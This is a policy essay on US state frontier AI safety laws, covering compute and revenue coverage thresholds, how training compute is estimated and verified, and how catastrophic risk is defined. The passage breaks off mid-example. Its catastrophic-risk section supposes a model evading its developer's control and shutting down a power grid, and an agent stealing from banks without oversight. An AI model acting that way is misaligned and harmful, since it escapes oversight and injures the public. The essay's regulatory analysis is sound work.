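# Writing the first US safety and security standards for frontier AI: what they must specify

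## What a frontier AI standard is, and which states acted first

A frontier AI safety and security standard is a set of legal rules for companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. It specifies which models and developers are covered, which harms developers must prevent, what testing, safeguards and security they must have in place, and who checks compliance. The harms are rare and very large: expert help with a biological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack carried out by a model without real human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. The United States has no binding federal standard. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the subject since September 2025, and California legislators introduced two stricter bills on December 7, 2026.

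### The basic terms

An AI model gets most of its behavior from training, rather than from code written line by line like ordinary software. During training, computers repeatedly run enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjust the numbers inside it, called model weights, to improve its outputs. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs." A thief who copies the files containing the weights and has the hardware to run them can use the model without the developer, and without the usage monitoring on the developer's servers.

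Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations), used to train a model. It is a convenient marker for legislators because more compute has generally meant a more capable model, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations, with general outputs and many possible uses. A computing cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second at full theoretical speed would take about eleven and a half days to reach that threshold.

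An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might ask it for help with the hard steps in making a pathogen and have biologists grade the answers, or give it software with a known flaw and see whether it breaks in. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to ask. Drafters therefore need to consider who runs the tests and whether anyone else can repeat them.

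### Disclosure, process and performance rules

Rules for AI developers can require them to publish their safety test results, to run prescribed tests, or to release only models that pass those tests. Much of the argument over state legislation has been about which of these to require.

A disclosure duty requires a developer to say what it does. Under SB 53, for example, a developer releasing a new frontier model must publish a transparency report giving the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part, though they can meet this duty by reporting that none did.

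A process standard requires the developer to follow set steps. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the vetoed forerunner of SB 53, a developer would have had to assess before release whether its model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm," which in most cases meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, and then take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place.

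A performance standard sets a level of safety and lets the developer decide how to reach it. SB 1047 also had one. A developer could not release a covered model, no matter how diligently it had tested, if an "unreasonable risk" remained that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

Performance standards are hard to set when risk is hard to measure. Engineers can measure the forces on a crash-test dummy, but there is no agreed scale for the risk that a language model will help someone build a weapon. SB 1047 set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable" risk. In judging a developer's care, courts would have considered, among other things, whether its safety protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers with similarly powerful models. Even the strictest rule in the bill would therefore have depended partly on industry practice.

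### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed the Assembly on August 28, 2024 and the Senate the next day. It is still the fullest frontier AI standard that any US legislature has sent to a governor, and later drafters have mostly either borrowed from it or cut it down. Its main requirements followed the life of a model:

- Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated, well-funded attackers. It had to be able to shut down promptly the training run, the model and every derivative under its control. It also had to adopt a written safety and security protocol, with a testing procedure, in terms specific enough for a third party to tell whether the company was following it.
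- Before release, or any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, came the assessment, record-keeping and safeguards described above, along with reasonable care to make the model's actions traceable to it.
- Every year, from 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a compliance statement for the Attorney General.
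- Developers had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the Attorney General. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations, including yearly updates to the compute thresholds. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model with $100 million of training compute, the minimum the bill would ordinarily have covered, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

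Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected first that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wrote that such a law had to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

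The objection about small models had a basis in the bill. State officials could have changed the compute threshold from 2027 on, but the $100 million cost floor for newly trained models was fixed in the statute, so they could never have covered a dangerous model that cost less to train. Yet the objection does not explain why Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, because that law's coverage is also narrow. It too selects models by training compute and has no test for high-risk settings, and it reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." SB 53 differed from the vetoed bill in how much it demanded of the developers it covered.

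In the same message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

### The California Report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leaders in AI to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. Three of its authors later summed up the report's principles as transparency and "trust but verify" in a statement included in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). They were the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li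 and Jennifer Tour Chayes.

The reasoning behind the phrase starts from a dilemma about evidence. AI changes fast enough that an early rule may entrench the wrong practice, while a late one may leave the public exposed. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out the proposed way through. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own risk management and makes them disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check the claims, and legislators use what comes out to write better rules. (Cuéllar belonged to the Carnegie study's writing group as well, so it is a sympathetic account of the approach and not an outside test of it.)

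California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025. It requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and they may not retaliate against employees who raise serious safety concerns. The law omits its predecessor's requirements for a shutdown capability and compulsory audits, its board, and its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A California Legislature analysis called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch."

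The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 therefore made publishing a framework a legal duty. The law provides for little outside verification, though. A developer has to describe its approach to using third parties to assess risk, but that duty doesn't require it to hire any.

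### New York, Illinois and California's second round

New York came close to enacting a stricter law. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The law firm Willkie explained in *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) that this text would have barred a developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This is the same performance standard as SB 1047's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, she reportedly signed it as passed, on the understanding that legislators would make the changes she wanted in January.

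In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity," as quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York responded by removing the ban on unreasonably risky deployment rather than making it more specific. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the whole article and replaced it with text that follows SB 53 nearly word for word in its definitions and its framework duty. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The ban had been in a signed statute for a little over three months when the amendment was signed.

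The New York law partly copies California's, but it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, while California's requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each one. New York also created an office inside its Department of Financial Services to run the law, which large developers must pay for, and gave the department power to make rules.

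Illinois added a requirement for outside audits when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the law as modeled in significant part on those of California and New York. The engrossed text of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, predates the final enrolled copy. Under that text, the framework duty begins on January 1, 2028, and each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year from the same date.

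California returned to verification on September 9, 2026, when Newsom approved SB 813, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a legislative tracking page. The bill sets up a scheme for independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies that assess AI systems. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes two bills introduced on the first day of the next session, neither of which is law. AB 1 would bring in evaluators assigned by the state, and SB 27 would let officials limit the computing power a company devotes to frontier AI research.

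### Who was first, and at what

Three of these laws are each claimed to be the first in the nation. The claims are compatible if each is limited to what its law covers.

SB 53 was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* concludes. California was first partly because of when the two governors signed. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act three months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, but Governor Hochul did not sign the act until December.

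Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. SB 1047 would have required them from January 2026 if it had become law.

California's September 2026 claim to be first is the one that is too broad. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, presents SB 813 as the first framework for independent, third-party assessments of AI risk. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports a wider claim, that SB 813 and a companion bill set the first standards for third-party audits. But the Illinois text already required auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, have demonstrated competence, and hold no financial interest in the company they audit. California can still fairly claim the first state scheme for the assessors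 themselves, as distinct from a requirement that a developer hire one.

### Standards the developers write themselves

None of these first measures is a government-written standard for how safe a frontier model must be. Sorting their main provisions by type of rule shows this gap.

| Measure | Status | Disclosure | Set steps | Required level of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Safety protocol, audit report, incidents | Steps before training and release; annual audit | No release at unreasonable risk of critical harm |
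| RAISE Act as signed | Replaced March 2026 | Safety protocol, incidents | Safeguards; annual review of protocol | No deployment at unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| SB 53 | Law | Framework, transparency report, incidents | Annual review of framework | None |
| RAISE Act as amended | Law, effective January 2027 | As SB 53, plus a filing with the state | Annual review of framework | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, effective January 2027 | As SB 53, plus audit report | Annual review of framework; annual audit from 2028 | None |

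The three laws in force or about to take effect go beyond disclosure by requiring a large developer to comply with its own framework. The developer largely decides what that framework contains. SB 53 lists ten subjects it must address, including the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to decide when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but does not specify where those thresholds should lie.

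Suppose one company promises to restrict any model that gives a biology student meaningful help with a pathogen, and another promises to act only when a model can guide a complete novice through the entire process. If both release equally capable models that can help the student but not guide the novice, and neither adds any restriction, only the first company has broken the law, so its stricter promise exposed it to more legal risk. A company can also rewrite its promise without anyone's approval, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Illinois audit does not solve this problem, because the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework section of the act, and the developer still sets the thresholds in its framework.

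In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey makes a serious case that lawmakers were right to begin with compulsory disclosure, arguing that detailed rules cannot keep up with AI development. Published frameworks also give legislators something to compare, and a later statute could turn the best of them into a common minimum. But this argument supports disclosure only as a first step and depends on somebody taking the next one. *Trust but Verify* itself says that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter."

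Government could set the content of a frontier AI standard in two ways. New York's financial regulator could try to set some of it through its rulemaking power, without a new statute, or a legislature could write it into law. AB 1 goes furthest in the second direction, since it would let state officials order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. Either route would give the country its first frontier AI standard in which someone other than the developer decides what counts as safe enough, apart from New York's original text, which was on the statute books for only a few months.

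## Deciding which models and developers are covered

Drafters have to decide first which models and developers a standard covers, because it offers no protection from a model it leaves out. California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds: more than 10^26 operations for the model, and more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year for the developer and its affiliates combined. A developer is covered by the law if its model crosses the compute threshold, and has heavier duties if it also crosses the revenue threshold.

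In California, the basic transparency report, incident reporting and whistleblower protections apply to every frontier developer. Only large frontier developers must have a frontier AI framework, publish risk assessments and, in Illinois, undergo annual audits. They must also send California summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

The revenue threshold came late in the drafting of SB 53. According to a July 2025 committee analysis (California State Assembly, 2025), members added a $100 million revenue test to the existing compute test to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September, the bill's backers had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million in response to opposition, according to a later Assembly analysis.

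A developer can fall under the law before it finishes a model. The definition of "frontier developer," which the California Department of Technology reproduces on its website, includes anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. A company therefore needs to estimate how much computing power it will use before it starts training.

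### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate the training compute of most language models by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how the weights should change. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, and the estimate includes only these active parameters.

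Take a model with 500 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

The law covers this model. It doesn't cover a model with 300 billion active parameters trained on the same data, because the total is 7.2 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold of 10^26. But the statute also counts "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely. If the developer of the smaller model uses 4 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.12 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. Any amount above 2.8 × 10^25 would put it over the threshold.

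Without this rule, a developer could stop the original run just short of the threshold and do the rest of the work afterwards. The wording still leaves some questions about what to count. If half of those 4 × 10^25 operations went into generating the attempts and half into updating the weights, counting only the updates would bring the total to 9.2 × 10^25, and the model would not be covered. "Computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes both halves, but a drafter could add a sentence to make this clear. The statute doesn't mention failed training runs or the computing power used to have another model write training data.

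There is a larger gap when two companies build one model in turn. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a second company adds 2 × 10^25 operations. The total exceeds 10^26, so the result is a frontier model under California's wording. But neither company is a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. That requirement also protects a small business that downloads a frontier model and adjusts it slightly, so a better fix would be to cover a second developer only if its own contribution is large.

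A hardware calculation gives a second estimate. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed, needs about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster of 30,000 such chips would take a little over three months. At a rental price of $1.50 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $104 million.

### How many models are over the threshold

*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, identifies Grok-3 as the first model over the 10^26 threshold. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, seven months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* is therefore wrong to state that no current foundation model meets the threshold and that it lies several orders of magnitude above current training runs.

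In its separate list of large models, Epoch AI puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, more than four times the threshold, and rates the estimate as high-precision. It puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but calls that figure speculative, and the probable range extends below the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25, was below the threshold by less than a factor of two. Brookings also counts five to eight companies under the law, which suggests that some developers are training models at least close to that size.

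Epoch's list is too old to give a current count, since its newest models date from mid-2025. Epoch's median projection was about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. For 2030, the median was 235, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. The median assumes that the number of notable models released each year keeps growing by 18 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, which is some reason to expect a number below the median.

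These figures also exclude versions made by further training the same base model. A developer may have to produce a new transparency report for a substantially modified version, so officials could receive many more reports than there are models in Epoch's count. The number of companies should grow more slowly than the number of models, because one company can train many models.

### What a training total leaves out

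Training compute is a proxy for dangerous ability, and several developments weaken the connection. Better training methods let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. If efficiency tripled each year, an ability that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations today would take 4 × 10^25 next year, well under the threshold. Evidence suggests the effect is already large. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) examined a pending California bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations. They judged that a newly trained model below that line can probably already beat larger models several months older. Although they support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, they recommend removing or revising its exemption for smaller models.

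The largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. The threshold can therefore be too low to single out frontier models and too high to catch a dangerous small one. Raising it to fix the first problem makes the second worse, and vice versa. A fixed threshold still has some value as an early warning, because the first model to reach a new ability will often be one of the largest, and its developer's disclosures can alert officials before smaller models catch up.

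Distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities, lets developers catch up with less compute. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of these outputs takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2 percent of the threshold. SB 53 counts later changes to a preceding model, but a new model trained on another model's outputs does not clearly count as a change to that model. The small model may therefore need no transparency report of its own, even if the large model's developer makes it. If an outside company makes it, that company may have no obligations under the law.

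A developer can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work for longer. A model with 300 billion active parameters performs about 6 × 10^11 operations per token, so working through a problem in a million tokens instead of a thousand takes a thousand times as much compute, while the training total stays the same. A test that gives the model little compute can therefore underestimate what a customer could do with more. Counting this compute toward the coverage threshold would be a poor solution, because a model's status would then depend on how heavily its customers used it. A better solution is to specify in the testing rules how much compute evaluators must give the model.

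SB 53 covers only models trained on broad data for general use, which excludes a system trained only on genetic sequences. Such specialized systems also fall well below its compute threshold. Epoch looked for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none. Lowering the general threshold enough to include them would also cover hundreds of ordinary models, since in May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 that were probably above 10^23. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 took a more precise approach, setting a threshold of 10^26 for models in general and a separate one of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. A state could copy that structure, but it would need to drop the general-use requirement for biological models.

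### Checking a developer's figure

Whether a model or developer is covered currently depends on the developer's own calculation of training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that neither the EU AI Act nor the Biden order included an independent technical means of checking the totals developers report. The state laws also lack one. Outsiders would need a model's parameter and token counts to make the estimate described above, but Stanford HAI reports that developers of the most capable models increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes.

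Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, but not precisely. When Epoch tried this on models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If its GPT-4.5 estimate were too low by that factor, the true figure would be 1.4 × 10^26, over the threshold. Epoch didn't use the method for "reasoning" models, which do extra computation before answering, because their scores may have a different relationship to training compute. Outsiders can be fairly confident about Grok-3, but not about models near the threshold, whose developers have the most reason to count compute in their own favor.

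Chip records would be better evidence. Cloud companies already record chip types and chip-hours to bill customers, and Ansari rates this monitoring as deployable now. It misses companies that own their data centers, and it can miss work that a developer splits between providers. Tamper-resistant counters on the chips would cover more of these cases, but Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. For now, a statute could require any developer that trains a model above a lower level, such as half the threshold, to keep its calculation and chip-hour records and show them to the state on request. This would also discourage companies from staying just below 10^26, a concern raised by critics cited by Brookings.

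### Cost, capability and spending as alternatives

According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*, New York's original RAISE Act defined a frontier model as one that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost. The act also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. A "large developer" was one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models. The act applied to any model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, but exempted accredited colleges doing academic research.

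At the price from the hardware calculation, training a distilled model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations and would have cost about $6 million, which is over the limit. The 30-billion-parameter model described earlier would have cost just under $2 million, so it would not have been covered.

The definition of a large developer left a bigger gap. An outside company that spent $6 million distilling someone else's frontier model would have made a "frontier model," but the act would not have covered the company because its total spending would have been far below $100 million. The $5 million test mattered only for companies that were already large developers. Drafters who want to cover outside distillers have to impose duties on them regardless of their total spending.

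Cost tests also weaken as computing gets cheaper. At $1.50 per chip-hour, training a model with 10^26 operations costs just over $100 million, enough to meet the $100 million threshold. At $1.00, training the same model costs about $69 million, so it falls below the threshold even though it is just as capable. New York's March 2026 amendment replaced the spending test for developers with California's revenue test.

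The EU AI Act sets a lower compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and it requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Epoch's list contained 33 models above 10^25, but only two with a numerical estimate above 10^26. In *RTFB*, a reading of the two bills introduced on December 7, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that AB 1 would lower California's model threshold to 10^25. Researchers whom Ansari cites have advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. A lower threshold covers more of the efficient models, but it also covers many old ones and would need replacing sooner.

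Covering models by capability comes closest to what legislators care about. The think tank Third Way argues that capturing the most concerning capabilities matters more than finding the technically correct definition of a frontier model. But if capability were the only criterion, a developer would have to run dangerous-capability tests to find out whether the law required them, and one that tested carelessly might find nothing and conclude that it was exempt. Developers also can't test a model's capabilities before training it, when they should already be protecting the weights from theft.

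Capability works better as a supplement to a compute threshold than as a replacement for it. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. A state could give an official the same power, based on evidence such as test results or an incident. This would be the most direct way to cover efficient and distilled models that a compute threshold misses, and it wouldn't force every small developer to prove its model harmless.

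Spending is a better measure than revenue of which companies can afford the heavier duties. Under current law, a startup with $2 billion from investors but no revenue could train the most capable model in the world without having to produce a framework. AB 1 would instead define large frontier developers as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). At the price used above, that is roughly the cost of one training run of 10^26 operations, so the test would exempt few companies that train a model of that size within a year. Among companies training models with 10^25 operations, where a run costs about $10 million, the test would separate large companies from small ones.

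SB 27 uses a higher figure. Its strictest rules would apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^25 operations and spent more than $1 billion in the past 12 months on frontier research and development, including staff pay. Lifland and colleagues point out that only spending on models above 10^25 operations counts toward the $1 billion. A company might therefore move research to smaller models to stay under the spending threshold. Counting all spending on general-purpose AI research would remove that incentive and spare accountants from deciding which experiments were "frontier."

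### California's annual review

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year and recommend any changes to the legislature. It must take five things into account, set out in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, with a duty to align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes
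- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government
- whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them
- how simple the test is to apply
- whether someone other than the developer can verify the result

Stakeholder input is a matter of procedure and doesn't favor any particular test. The other four considerations do separate them.

| Coverage test | Match with other rules | Known in advance | Simplicity | Outside verification |
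|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | New York and Illinois; a federal order revoked in 2025 | Yes, if the developer plans its later training | Good, apart from disputes over what to count | Weak near the threshold |
| 10^25 operations | EU AI Act | As above | As above | As above |
| $500 million revenue | New York and Illinois | Yes, from last year's accounts | Good | Good where accounts are public |
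| $100 million and $5 million compute cost | Original RAISE Act only | Roughly, from the budget | Fair; owned chips need an agreed price | Weak without company records |
| Capability | EU designation power, as a supplement | No | Poor | Needs access to the model |
| Research spending | Pending California bills | Mostly, from past spending | Fair; "frontier" research needs a definition | Needs access to accounts |

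Compute does well on the five considerations because a developer can calculate it early and with little effort. Capability does worst, even though it is closest to the danger, partly because none of the five considerations is how well a criterion predicts harm. The department can still take this into account, because the statute also directs it to make the definitions reflect technological developments and scientific literature. Its strongest recommendation would be to keep a compute threshold for automatic coverage, add a power to designate models by capability, and replace revenue with research spending.

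Aligning with federal definitions gives the department little guidance at present. The 10^26 figure matched the Biden order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and Congress has not enacted a definition since. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious federal frontier AI bills as of December 4, 2026. If one became law with its own definition, the department would have to align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allowed.

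The department stopped accepting public input on June 1, 2026, and its first report is due by January 1, 2027. No recommendations appear to be public as of early December. California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filed report in August.

The proposals that Governor Newsom released in November came from a separate review by the Government Operations Agency. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which commissioned them, listed topics such as onsite evaluators and shutdown switches, but not the coverage definitions. The proposals still bear on coverage because, as summarized in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they call for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow." Taken literally, that would remove the coverage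 threshold for the most basic duties. It would then matter a lot how light those duties were, since a company that fine-tunes a small model for customer service can't reasonably run the tests expected of a frontier developer.

The department can recommend new definitions but can't change them itself. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, but lawmakers replaced that power with the annual report. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy had called for thresholds that are "flexible and readily updated," as quoted by the law firm BCLP. An annual recommendation only partly meets that aim. If the legislature acted on the first report through an ordinary bill in 2027, the new definition would take effect on January 1, 2028. By then, the largest training runs would be more than four times as big as when the department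 reported, based on Epoch's median projection that training compute will grow 4.6-fold a year.

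## Defining catastrophic risk and setting capability thresholds

SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk" for all the harms that developers covered by the law need to guard against. The term determines what a large frontier developer's framework must cover, and no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition.

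The definition of catastrophic risk describes harm to the public, but a developer can only test its model's capabilities, so someone has to decide how much capability creates too much risk. The state laws leave that decision to the developer.

### What counts as catastrophic

The California Legislature limited "catastrophic risk" to "foreseeable and material" risks. Courts generally ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, so a developer couldn't count on escaping the definition by declining to test. "Material" rules out trivial risks, but the statute doesn't specify how likely the harm has to be. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 51 people amounts to about 0.005 expected deaths a year (the chance multiplied by the number of deaths). The same chance of an attack that kills a million people amounts to 100. A court might call only the larger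 risk material, but the statute doesn't set a cutoff between them.

The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. Storage is on the list because a thief could copy the weights from a badly protected server. The model doesn't have to be the only cause. If an attacker uses it to find out why their experiments keep failing and then succeeds, the model has contributed materially, even though a person did all the laboratory work. Trivial help, such as correcting the spelling in a list of supplies, is not a material contribution.

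The harm must also involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The natural reading counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would be enough. An attack that killed 45 people and did $900 million in property damage would fall short, because the law doesn't provide a way to combine casualties with property losses. Property can be intangible, so stolen cryptocurrency probably counts. It is less clear whether sales that a company loses while its computers are down would count.

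All of this harm must come from "a single incident," which the statute doesn't define. A hundred thousand frauds of $20,000 each would cost the victims $2 billion, but if each fraud is its own incident, none comes near the limit. It is less obvious that the frauds are separate incidents if one AI agent carried out all of them on a single instruction. To cover that case, a drafter could treat a connected series of acts as one incident.

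Finally, the model must do one of three things in the incident:

- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The law excludes information that people can already find in much the same form outside AI models, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. The cases below assume that the harm was foreseeable and that the model contributed materially to it.

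| Event | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model guides a novice through making a nerve agent, which kills 60 people | Yes | Expert-level help with a chemical weapon |
| A model helps someone build a truck bomb, which kills 60 people | No | Conventional explosives are not on the list, and a person directs the attack |
| Criminals choose the targets and direct each step while a model writes ransomware that does $2 billion in damage | Probably not | Humans oversee the attack |
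| An agent with a one-line goal breaks into banks on its own and steals $2 billion | Probably | Cyberattack and theft without meaningful oversight |
| A model escapes its developer's servers and shuts down a power grid, seriously injuring 200 people | Yes | Evades its developer's control |
| A model repeats a passage from a chemistry textbook, which an attacker uses to kill 60 people | No | The information is public |

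The ransomware case is the most important gap. Someone who uses a model to find a way into a network, write the malicious code and draft the ransom note is still supervising the model, so even $2 billion in damage may fall outside the definition. The weapons provision covers help given to a human attacker, so it doesn't require the model to act unsupervised. Adding expert-level help with a cyberattack to the list would close the gap.

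The list also leaves out models that speed up AI research, which could bring all the other dangers sooner. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended keeping a definition in line with SB 53's but requiring developers to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate or amplify the other three.

Under the exclusion for public information, a developer can point out that a library book contains the same instructions, but not that a rival's chatbot gives them. This limit is useful because otherwise each developer could excuse its model by pointing to one already released. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows comparison with other developers' models. If similarly capable models are publicly available with few safeguards, the company considers the risk added by its own release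 likely to be low.

### From a harm to a testable threshold

Testing a model can't measure catastrophic risk directly. An evaluation can show whether the model gives good advice on a failed experiment, but how many people that advice might kill also depends on how many people want to carry out an attack, whether they can get the materials, and how soon doctors notice the first cases. A capability threshold gives developers something they can test instead, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards apply.

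An example with invented numbers shows how to get from the harm to the threshold. In the scenario, a small group with basic training in biology releases a known pathogen in a city and kills 1,000 people. The scenario is this specific because experts asked to estimate the likelihood of "bioterrorism" might each have a different attack in mind.

The next figure is the baseline, or the risk without the model. Suppose the yearly chance of this attack is 0.10 percent, which comes to 1 expected death a year. With the model available and no safeguards in place, the chance rises to 0.15 percent, or 1.5 expected deaths. The model's added risk is the difference:

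(0.0015 − 0.0010) × 1,000 = 0.5 expected deaths a year

If the tolerance, meaning the most added risk that anyone may impose, is 0.1 expected deaths a year, safeguards have to remove 0.4 of the 0.5:

0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 80 percent

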